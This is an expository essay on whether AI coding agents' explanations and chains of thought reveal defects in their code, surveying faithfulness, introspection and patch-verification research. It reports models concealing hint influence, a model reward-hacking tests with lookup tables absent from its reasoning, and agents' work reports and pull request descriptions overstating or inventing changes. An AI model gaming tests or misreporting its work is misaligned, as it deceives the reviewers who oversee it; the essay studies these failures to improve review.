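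The figures depend heavily on the details of the test. In Young's version DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% rather than 39%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had been updated. A different automatic judge would have put the overall figure at 82.6%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. A coding agent often works from its own earlier output, so this last kind of influence is common.

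Where the model acknowledges the hint also matters to a reviewer. By a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may also arise because the question asked for a single choice, and a brief answer leaves out most of the reasoning. A pull request description resembles the final answer, so a reviewer who reads only the description may miss an influence that the chain of thought mentioned.

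### Ordinary reasoning above a lookup table

The hint tests use artificial influences on questions unrelated to code. Jia and colleagues studied a more realistic influence, the tests that a coding model has to pass. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, to repair faulty programs from coding contests. They showed it the faulty code and some of the tests, and rewarded it for passing those tests. Its success rate on them soon approached 100%, while its success rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

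The model had learned to write lookup tables. If the visible tests check that an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of 5 gives 25, a lookup table lists only those two pairs, so it passes both tests but has no entry for 4. Under standard training, the model frequently submitted such a table, but its chain of thought almost never contained the table and instead described an ordinary search for the bug.

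The researchers then changed the training so that only the chain-of-thought tokens contributed directly to the updates. The model still wrote lookup tables, but they now appeared in its reasoning too. A 12-billion-parameter version of the model showed similar trends. The tables' earlier absence from the reasoning was therefore at least partly a result of how the model was trained.

The explanation rule would have failed badly on the original model, which gave a sensible account of debugging and submitted code that did not work. But anyone who opened the patch could have seen the table. The experiment used small models and a reward that was easy to exploit, so it shows that a model's reasoning can fail to match its code in this way, but not how often this happens in the agents that programmers use.

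A chain of thought can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) treats it as an observable proxy for an agent's understanding of the task, and cites earlier findings that it reveals substantially more about an agent's behaviour than actions alone.

### What a model can find out about itself

A later account could be more faithful than the chain of thought if the model could inspect its own workings. Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. For a model, the question is whether it can report something about itself that an outsider could not work out from the same text.

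Some apparent successes don't pass this test. Comsa and Shanahan found that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. But the sentence itself contains clues to the setting, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* concludes from later work by Song and colleagues that the model was relying on those clues, which anyone could use.

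Other results give stronger evidence that models can report on themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to what a code reviewer wants to know, which is whether a model can correctly report what influenced its decision. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying things, and the models then reported those weights accurately. However, the researchers acknowledged that the models might have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the decision as it happened.

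In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey counts an accurate report as introspective only if it also depends on the internal state it describes and the model did not simply infer that state from its own earlier output. Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern for a concept directly to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed anything, and Claude models sometimes did. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while altering hidden states, and found that the alterations affected both whether the model reported an intervention and where it said the intervention was.

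Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results amount to self-monitoring. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they had detected something unusual but couldn't tell where it came from. In other experiments, models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models, so a model could succeed without access to its own activations.

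Song and colleagues also reported a negative result with ordinary language. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence as mixed. Training may give models some self-knowledge. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level internal signals, but it leaves open whether models have privileged access to their own internal states without such training.

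Even a model that notices a concept planted in its activations, as in the positive results, may be unable to tell a reviewer why it sorted by order number. Inspecting its activations in a new session would not help much, because they would come from reading the code rather than writing it.

### Signs of error that the explanation leaves out

A model's activations can also contain information about whether a program is correct. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, gave models pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one faulty, and recorded the hidden states each program produced. They compared the states within each pair and found a direction along which correct and faulty programs tended to differ. They could then score a new program by how far along that direction its hidden states lay.

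They tested the scores on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each task, the method had to pick the one correct program out of four. They compared it with two alternatives, which were picking the program the model gave the highest probability, and asking the model whether each program was correct and using its stated confidence. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming tasks. For stated confidence, it gives the better result from two ways of asking.

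| Model | Most probable program | Stated confidence | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7% | 28.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen | 5.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| CodeLlama | 4.8% | 24.7% | 50.3% |
| OpenCoder | 6.4% | 27.3% | 56.3% |

Guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. For three of the four models, stated confidence did little or no better than that, while hidden states did about twice as well.

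Every correct program was the benchmark's own reference solution, and every faulty one came from a language model. The figures in the first column are probably very low because the faulty programs were in a style that models tend to produce, which made them score as more likely. The hidden-state method might also have picked out the reference solution by its style. But style cannot fully explain that method's results. In a second experiment, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used it to choose among a model's own attempts, and on HumanEval, an easier set of tasks, it improved the success rate by 21.3% on average.

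In August, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reported a more demanding test, covering 576 combinations of model, data and method. The best setting on BigCodeBench identified the correct program 71–77% of the time across all four models, but no single setting was best on both BigCodeBench and HumanEval. Accuracy depended even more on the examples used to find the direction. On BigCodeBench, it averaged 52% with pairs from BigCodeBench itself, 35% with pairs from a set of beginners' tasks, and 22%, roughly chance, with tasks that another model had made up.

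Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also tried to remove differences in style by planting a single bug in a copy of each correct program. On BigCodeBench, a direction in the hidden states based on these pairs separated the correct program from the buggy copy in 83.3% of new pairs. But when the researchers used the same direction to choose among four independently written programs, they picked the correct one only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction based on the original pairs. On HumanEval the drop was much smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%. Distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is apparently a different task from judging whether an independently written program works.

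The results show that a model's hidden states can contain signs of a defect that are missing from what the model writes about its confidence. Its explanation of the code may omit them too. But these signs are not a direct readout of whether the code is correct, and a classifier may extract information from the hidden states that the model never uses.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained very small models so that facts about a program could be read almost perfectly from the hidden states. Given a correct sorting function, one model labelled the function's running time correctly but then explained, in fluent English, that the code added up a list. This extreme example is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately paired programs with the wrong explanations in the training data. It does show that a model's explanation can fail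 to use information that is in its hidden states.

The main danger of the explanation rule is that the reviewer will miss an error. A junior programmer who has doubts about a patch may reveal them when asked a few questions. A model can explain its code clearly and confidently even when its activations contain evidence of an error, and in ordinary use the reviewer sees only the explanation.

### People also invent reasons

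People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts a similar bias in models. When the correct answer always came first in a prompt's examples, models followed the pattern but did not mention it in their reasoning.

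People also rely on indirect cues to judge their own minds more than they realise. Singh and colleagues cite work by Koriat showing that people who seem to be inspecting their memory may be using cues such as how familiar something feels. People, like models, can therefore give invented reasons. Models even have one advantage here, because an agent can leave a chain of thought written before the code, and few juniors keep such a record.

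But a junior's explanation can be useful even if the junior invented it on the spot. When asked why the code sorts dates as text, the junior can answer without observing their own mind, by thinking about dates and text and saying whatever seems true. Some philosophers think people gain much of their self-knowledge this way, finding out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. The junior's answer contains the mistake because the junior uses the same beliefs to write code and to talk about it.

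The addition example shows that a model can lack this connection. It may have learned to do a task one way and explain it another, so a correct explanation does not guarantee that the process behind the output was sound. For code, the separation is probably only partial. A model that misunderstands a date format may well make the same mistake in both the function and the explanation, in which case a reviewer can catch it as they could with a junior programmer's.

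A week later, the junior may still remember copying the sort from a website or misreading the task, and can say so when asked. A model in a new session has no memory of writing the code and can only infer what happened from the code and any records. A reviewer who wants to know why the agent sorted by order number should look for the chain of thought from the original session, and treat a new session's answer as a second reader's opinion of the code.

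## Whether a model's wrong explanations predict defective code

The first two premises of the explanation rule are doubtful for models, but the rule might still work if the same misunderstanding often causes errors in both the code and the explanation. That depends on the other two premises, which are that a failed explanation reveals a gap in understanding and that such gaps make defects more likely. For students, several comparisons gave a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

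### Student questions put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the kind of questions that students had answered about their own programs. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but the study closely copies the student experiments.

The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 until they had ten different programs for each of six beginners' exercises, such as averaging the positive numbers in a list. They kept only programs that passed their tests. From these 60 programs they generated 399 multiple-choice questions, for example about which line ends a loop or what values a variable takes. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 88%. GPT-3.5 had written all the programs, so only it was answering questions about its own code. It received each program in a fresh prompt, without the context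 in which it had written the program.

Every program had passed its tests, so all 122 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, about two per program, would have been false alarms under the explanation rule. The study included no failing programs, so it cannot give a likelihood ratio. GPT-3.5 might have made more mistakes about faulty code, or just as many.

The researchers classified the wrong answers by the first error in each explanation. The table shows the main kinds.

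| First error in the explanation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Typical of people too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes steps the program would not take | 31 | 10 | Yes |
| Answers a slightly different question | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| Stays too general to settle the answer | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Mistakes one element of code for another | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Miscounts lines | 30 | 13 | No |
| Gives a valid explanation that contradicts the answer | 17 | 1 | No |
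| Invents support for a wrong answer | 3 | 14 | No |

One of GPT-3.5's humanlike mistakes was to call `sum` a variable, when it is Python's built-in function for adding up a list. GPT-4 made a stranger mistake when it invented support for a wrong answer. Asked where a loop ended, it chose line 6 instead of line 7. It then explained that both lines were inside the loop, but still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. GPT-4 almost always gave its answer before explaining it, so it had to justify whatever answer it had already given.

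A wrong explanation is poor evidence here that a model misunderstands its program. A model that miscounts lines has trouble with numbering, a skill it didn't need to write the program. Students also find different questions hard. In earlier studies, they got only 30–50% of questions right when tracing a program's execution, which was worse than either model. But they got more than 70% right on questions about names and lines, while GPT-3.5 found the end of a loop only 40% of the time. A reviewer who has learned from juniors which wrong answers are worrying would therefore misjudge GPT-3.5.

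### Checking the claims in 400 agent runs

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang and colleagues looked for gaps in understanding that should matter more, namely false beliefs about the code and the task. Four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code bases. The patch passed the benchmark's tests in 212 of the 400 runs and failed in the other 188.

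Another model then extracted from the chains of thought every statement about the task that could be checked against evidence. These statements concerned how the existing code behaves, where it falls short, what the task requires, and whether a particular mechanism would meet a requirement. Splitting them into single claims gave 76,537 claims, or about 191 per run. The researchers checked 2,149 of these by hand and found that 93.3% were correctly extracted and sorted.

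An AI agent checked each claim against the original code base, where it could run commands, and against the documentation of the libraries involved. It had to cite evidence to confirm or refute a claim. It did not see the patch or the test results, so it could not judge a claim by the run's outcome. The agent refuted 11.2% of the claims. The researchers reviewed 896 of these refutations and agreed with 86.3%, which lowers the estimated error rate to 9.6%. The true rate may be higher, because they did not look for false claims the agent had missed.

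The models were wrong about the task less often than about the code. The agent refuted 5.5% of claims about requirements, 13.5% of claims about existing code, and 14.7% of claims that some mechanism would work. A model can usually find the requirements in the task description, but it has to infer how the code behaves after reading only part of it.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
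| Misstatement: the right object, but wrong about what it does | 53.3% | Looking up item "NaN" (not a number) in a list gives 0. In fact it gives the list's first item. |
| Overgeneralisation: true only under some conditions | 24.7% | All of a browser's workarounds for faulty websites have automatically generated names. In fact one has a name set by hand. |
| Misreference: a wrong or non-existent object | 11.3% | A setting is called `MaxConnIdleTime`. Its real name is `ConnMaxIdleTime`. |
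| Omission: leaves out cases that also apply | 10.7% | A database module uses a certain library only for locking. In fact it also uses it to set the version. |

About a third of confirmed errors were false claims about existing code. They are hard to spot because the functions and files they mention all exist. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a function to validate some settings and assumed that the program would call it when loading them. The program validated only its top-level settings, so the function never ran and invalid settings got through.

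### A likelihood ratio of about 1.02

If false beliefs of this kind were a useful warning, they should appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

| | At least one faulty claim | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 186 | 2 | 188 |
| Succeeded | 205 | 7 | 212 |
| Total | 391 | 9 | 400 |

Faulty claims appeared in 98.9% of failed runs and 96.7% of successful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Finding a faulty claim in the chain of thought therefore raises the estimated chance of failure only from 47.0%, the overall failure rate, to 47.6%. Only two of the nine runs without a faulty claim failed, but nine runs are too few to rely on.

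The ratio is close to 1 largely because a chain of thought contains so many claims. If each claim had an independent 9.6% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim among *n* would be 1 − 0.904ⁿ, which is 64% for 10 claims, 87% for 20 and nearly 100% for 191. Some runs contained no false claims, so real errors must cluster. Still, even a senior programmer who made 191 statements about an unfamiliar code base would probably get some wrong. A junior answering a reviewer's question makes only a few statements, so a false one stands out more.

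Counting a model's faulty claims helps only a little in predicting whether its code is defective. Failed runs averaged 25.2 faulty claims and successful runs 17.9, mainly because the failed runs contained more claims of every kind. The two runs with the most faulty claims, 128 each, both succeeded. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others didn't, the proportion of false claims was 1.9 percentage points higher in the failed runs, which could be due to chance. The newer model in each family solved more tasks than the older one but made more faulty claims because it reasoned at greater length.

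### How two thirds of the failures still trace back to a faulty claim

Wang and colleagues nevertheless traced 127 of the 188 failures to faulty claims. For each failed run, they wrote a correction that made the patch pass its tests, which showed what was wrong with the patch. They then read the whole chain of thought for false claims that could have led to the defect, and found 182 in all.

In one of these runs, an agent had to stop ordinary users of a discussion forum from creating certain reserved tags. It considered whether its check should be case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact." But the forum converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag "locked".

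This result is compatible with a likelihood ratio of 1.02 because only about one in 26 of the faulty claims in failed runs led directly to a defect. Agents recovered from some of the others. Qwen3.8, for example, assumed that a program would treat version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, but corrected itself when its own check failed. Other claims were wrong about something the patch didn't depend on. One agent wrongly believed that all the browser's workarounds had generated names, which did no harm because the one it was adding did. Successful runs also contain many such harmless errors. A reviewer who finds a false belief therefore can't reliably infer a defect from it, even though someone who already knows what is wrong with a patch can often trace the defect back to a false belief.

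Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, also worked backwards, from 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. They looked for the error that decided each outcome, and most often it was in what the agent believed or how it used information. The deciding error had occurred by the seventh step in half the runs, but half showed no outward sign of trouble until about the sixteenth.

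### Replaying the runs with a correction

Wang and colleagues tested whether the false beliefs had caused the defects by replaying each failed run to just before the agent submitted its patch. They then sent the agent a message correcting one of the 182 claims and asked it to revise the patch. In 162 replays (89.0%), it fixed the linked defect. The median revision changed 13 lines, compared with 101 for the original patches. Only 21 replays (11.5%) solved the task, since many patches had other defects. Correcting all the linked claims in a run at once solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks.

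The replays show that the right information was usually enough for the agent to repair the defect. The researchers also take them as confirmation that the claims caused the defects, but the replays are less conclusive about that. A message that corrects a belief about some piece of code also points the agent to that code, so the agent might have found the defect even if the false belief had played no part in it. A stronger test would correct the belief when it first appeared and see whether the defect still arose. The researchers decided against this because the agent might then have written a patch too different to compare with the original.

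In the remaining 61 failed runs, they found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some of these agents had reasoned correctly but made mistakes while editing. One wrote part of its patch by hand and declared that a new file had 77 lines when it had 81, so the file was cut short and the program would not build. Another planned to move several functions to a new file, but deleted one from the old file and never added it to the new one. A reviewer who questioned these agents about their plans would probably have heard good answers.

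The study tests the explanation rule only indirectly. The researchers took claims from the agent's chain of thought, which commercial models typically hide, rather than from answers to a reviewer. They also excluded claims about the agent's own edits, which make up most of an explanation of a patch, because their evidence came from the original code and the task.

### Flawed plans for shorter pieces of code

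The likelihood ratio was much higher in an earlier study, *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Annotators judged the chains of thought behind 1,023 pieces of code, mostly single functions from open-source projects, written by DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0. They found fault with the reasoning in 757 of the 813 cases where the code failed its tests (93%) and in 25 of the 210 where it passed (12%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 7.8.

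Some of the contrast with 1.02 is probably real. A chain of thought for a single function is close to a plan for it, so a flaw in the reasoning often ends up in the code. But for the failing code, the annotators had seen the error messages and a correct solution, and were looking for what had gone wrong. They judged the reasoning flawed for all 160 of DeepSeek-R1's functions that failed the tests and sound for all 70 that passed, which suggests that knowing the outcomes influenced them. The checking agent in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* didn't know the outcomes.

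More than half of the problems the annotators found came from the task description. One task, for instance, was to check whether a certain module was available, but the description did not name the module. The model used a placeholder, and its code failed. Hearing the model explain the placeholder would help a reviewer find the gap in the instructions, but would reveal little about what the model understands.

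Correct reasoning did not guarantee correct code either. Of the 241 chains of thought that the annotators judged correct, 56 led to code that failed. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on 200 programming-contest problems. The models' written analyses scored higher than their code, typically by up to 20 percentage points, and the gap was widest on problems of medium difficulty.

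### What agents report about their own changes

An agent's statement about its own patch is a different kind of evidence from a belief about the existing code. For example, the agent may say that the order page now shows the newest order first. If the task required this and the statement is false, the patch is defective, and a reviewer who refutes the statement has found the defect. But the reviewer can refute it only by reading or running the code, because the statement reads the same whether it is true or false.

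False statements of this kind are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that agents had given to developers with the records of the agents' work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. "Unfaithful" in the title refers to such claims, not to whether a report reveals how the model reached its output. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer objected, and found that 69% of them overstated what the work had achieved.

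One agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would exist before anything tried to use them. But the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, so the developer got the same errors after restarting the server. Another agent created four files, each recording a task to be done, and reported that the total had risen from six to fourteen, when it was actually ten. The files were fine. The explanation rule would have correctly flagged the first agent's work and wrongly flagged the second's. Yang and colleagues did not count how often each outcome happens, so their study doesn't yield a likelihood ratio.

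A reviewer might instead ask a model whether finished code is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject 2,180 implementations without being told who had written them. Half of the implementations were wrong, and the models judged correctly 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code, so the strict models were at most about 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong code as correct code.

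### Pull request descriptions and whether projects accept them

The explanation that reviewers see most often is the pull request description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each one a score based on three questions:

- Does the length of the description suit the amount of code changed?
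- Did the agent change the kinds of file, such as tests, that the description mentions?
- Does the wording fit the type of task?

The second question counts for 40% of the score and the others for 30% each. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent with the code.

This figure is much lower than the 37% for work reports, partly because the score does not account for what the code does. A description saying that the patch sorts orders newest first would score well even if the patch sorted them oldest first. On 600 pull requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, the score flagged 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly inconsistent. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and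 18.8% were generic or unfinished text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the others. If every rejected patch were defective and every accepted one sound, these figures would give an inconsistent description a likelihood ratio of about 9.6, higher than any other ratio for models. But more than half of the inconsistent descriptions came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 8 of those 234 pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, and the ratio falls to about 2.8. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty patches and for phrases announcing that the agent is starting work, so some of the rejected pull requests may have been abandoned drafts. An empty patch fails to do its task, but a reviewer can see that without questioning the explanation.

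Rejection is weak evidence of a defect. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an inspection by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Pull requests are also commonly rejected because someone else has already solved the problem. Maintainers read the description before they decide, so a bad description may lead them to reject good code. If so, the association between bad descriptions and lower acceptance reflects how reviewers react to the descriptions rather than defects in the code.

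Acceptance doesn't show that the code is correct either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the agent pull requests in the collection Gong and colleagues used had no recorded review, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 accepted patches that were supposed to make programs faster. Eighteen achieved the speedup the agent had claimed, three achieved a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Across 1,262 performance patches, acceptance depended more on the agent's track record in the project than on what the patch contained.

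Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 accepted agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% later needed a fix for a defect they had introduced. The odds were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. This count includes only defects that someone noticed and fixed within the 30 days. To find out whether inconsistent descriptions predict defects, researchers would have to test the patches thoroughly, including with tests the agent had not seen.

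## How an explanation can be turned into a check

A model's unchecked explanation is a weak sign of whether its code works. It becomes more useful when a reviewer derives a claim from it that could conflict with the code or the task. Under the repaired explanation rule, such a conflict is the warning sign, regardless of how well the author explained the code.

### A fluent explanation that fails

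Suppose the shop's order page shows ten orders at a time. The task is to work out how many pages a customer with at least one order needs, without leaving any page empty. An agent writes this function, in which `//` divides and drops the remainder:

```python
def page_count(orders):
    return len(orders) // 10 + 1
```

The agent explains that the division gives the number of full pages and that adding one makes room for the leftover orders. Most readers would accept this. If they tried 7, 12 and 25 orders, they would get the correct results of 1, 2 and 3 pages.

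But the explanation assumes that some orders are always left over. A reviewer can turn it into a condition: the pages must hold all the orders, and the last page must hold at least one. For *n* orders and *p* pages,

10 × (p − 1) < n ≤ 10 × p

With 20 orders, the function returns 3. The condition fails because 10 × 2 is not less than 20, and the customer gets a blank third page. A short program could test the condition on 100 order counts picked at random between 1 and 500. One count in ten is a multiple of ten, so the chance that none of the 100 tests reveals the defect is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

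The reviewer could also work backwards by putting the task aside, describing what the code does, and then comparing the description with the task. The function returns the number of full pages plus one, so a customer with exactly 20 orders gets three pages, the last of them empty. The task ruled out empty pages, so the description doesn't match it.

### Rebuilding the request from the patch

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, automate this backward comparison. Their method, RETRACE, checks a patch that a coding agent has produced for a reported problem. The same model that wrote the patch carries out every step of the check.

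1. The model reads the request and the record of the agent's work, but not the patch. It writes down the evidence the agent relied on, the reasoning that connects this evidence to a repair, and the repair the agent intended.
2. The model then reads the patch, together with a version of the record that leaves out the request and any restatement of it. From these it describes the problem that the patch appears to solve, including when the problem arises and how the behaviour changes. If the record states one intention and the patch does something else, the model follows the patch.
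3. The model compares this description with the real request. It labels them the same, partly the same or different, and lists the disagreements.
4. It also compares the patch with the intended repair from step 1, to see whether the fault lies in the plan, in the way the agent carried it out, or in both. The agent receives a list of specific changes and revises the patch. The check repeats until the model approves the patch or the agent has used up its allowance of revisions.

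Withholding the request matters because a reader who knows what a patch should do tends to assume that it does it. Someone who has just read "work out how many pages the customer needs" will probably assume that `page_count` does that. RETRACE doesn't fully separate the reader from the request, because the record still includes which files the agent opened and what it noticed there, which may reveal much of the request.

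Li and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects, using two models and two kinds of agent software. They compared it with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its patch directly against the request. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Agent software and model | Agent alone | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
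|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 281 of 500 (56.2%) | 274 (54.8%) | 316 (63.2%) |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 379 of 500 (75.8%) | 370 (74.0%) | 397 (79.4%) |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 64 (53.3%) | 68 (56.7%) |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 75 of 120 (62.5%) | 77 (64.2%) | 84 (70.0%) |

On the full set of 500, ordinary self-review made the results slightly worse while RETRACE improved them, which suggests that the backward description adds something beyond extra reasoning. The OpenHands results with GPT-5 mini are less clear. RETRACE solved 23 more tasks than the agent alone and Self-Refine solved 19 more, but each method was run only once, so the difference of four tasks could be chance.

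Li and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on 120 tasks. The agent alone solved 60. It solved 68 with only the reconstructed reasoning added, 68 with only the backward description, and 73 with the full method. With each part, the agent solved six tasks that it missed with the other, so the two parts seem to catch partly different errors.

These figures show that the whole procedure helps agents solve tasks, but not how often a "different" label marked a defective patch, so a reviewer can't get a likelihood ratio from them. The label also depends on the quality of the request, because many different patches will seem to match a vague bug report.

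### Earlier round trips

Researchers had already used round trips between code and descriptions to test models. Min, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced one such test, IdentityChain, in *Beyond Accuracy*. It rests on the idea that a trustworthy model should be consistent when it describes its own code and when it writes code from its own descriptions. According to *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024), the model writes a program from a person's description, summarises it, and writes a second program from the summary. The researchers then compare how well the two programs work.

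Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, applied a similar test to existing code. A model described a piece of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers then replaced the code with the description and asked the model to write the missing code. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the old code's tests.

A model can sometimes fill the gap from the surrounding code without needing the description. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a comment that said only "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the success rate:

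lift = success with the description − success with the empty comment

The lift is a rough measure of how much useful information the description contains. On HumanEval, DeepSeekCoder completed 40.2% of round trips, with a lift of 30.4 percentage points. Gemini Nano 2 completed 18.9%, but its lift was only 3.7 points, so it would have rebuilt most of that code without its own description.

A round trip of this kind tests whether a description fits the code, so wrong code can still pass. If a model accurately describes `page_count` as returning the number of full pages plus one, a second model will rebuild it with the blank page included, and the two versions will agree, so the defect goes unnoticed. If the model inaccurately describes it as returning "the number of pages needed", the rebuilt function will probably be correct and will disagree with the original at 20 orders, which exposes the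 defect. To find defects reliably, the reviewer has to compare the description with the request as well. Allamanis and colleagues also point out that a model can get a perfect score by reciting the code instead of describing it.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses several comparisons among three versions of each program: the code, a description in English, and a formal specification, which states in logic what must be true before and after the code runs. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be one of those numbers. Without the second requirement, a function that returned the maximum plus one would pass.

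Clover checks each pair of versions in both directions, which makes six checks. In one, a program called Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the specification. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one version from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, specifications by having Dafny try to prove them equivalent, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

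Sun and colleagues tried this on 60 textbook programs and four altered versions of each. They had made sure that the code in the altered versions still met the specification, so the proof alone would have passed all 240. The full set of checks rejected every one, but it also rejected 8 of the 60 correct programs, even with ten attempts at each check. A rejection was therefore 7.5 times as likely for an altered version as for a correct program.

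That figure is unlikely to hold for ordinary code. The programs were small and the descriptions exact, and the researchers had changed the code itself in only 60 of the 240 altered versions. The comparison of English descriptions was also weak, because GPT-4 often overlooked omissions when the two texts didn't contradict each other. The check that rejected the most altered versions ended with a proof of whether two specifications were equivalent.

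### Explanations that run

A reviewer has less to interpret if the explanation itself is a program. In *AutoCodeSherpa*, Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025) had a system of agents write explanations of reported bugs as programs. Each explanation states which inputs trigger the bug, what goes wrong in the output and, where possible, what is wrong inside the program at a particular line. The input and output conditions together form a property-based test, which generates many inputs and checks that a general statement holds for all of them. Testing `page_count` on random order counts would be an example of such a test.

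In one bug report, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had defined a function *f* that squares a number and a function *g* that doubles it. Evaluating *f*(*g*(2)) should have given 16, but SymPy returned the expression unchanged. The agent wrote a test stating that the same thing happens for every whole number in a certain range. It also identified the condition inside SymPy that triggers the bug, which is that one function has another as its argument.

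AutoCodeSherpa runs each test on the faulty program first. If some of the inputs don't trigger the bug, or trigger a different one, the agent has misunderstood the problem and has to revise the test. With GPT-5 mini, this raised the share of correct tests from 51.6% in first drafts to 73.4% in final versions. The agent produced a final test for 433 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

Kang and colleagues then used the tests to judge patches written by another agent, SpecRover. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests and behaved the same as the human developer's patch.

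| | AutoCodeSherpa's test failed | Test passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect patch | 105 | 140 | 245 |
| Correct patch | 19 | 132 | 151 |
| Total | 124 | 272 | 396 |

The test failed for 43% of the incorrect patches and 13% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. This is much better than the ratio of 1.02 for a faulty claim in a chain of thought. A patch that passed was still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

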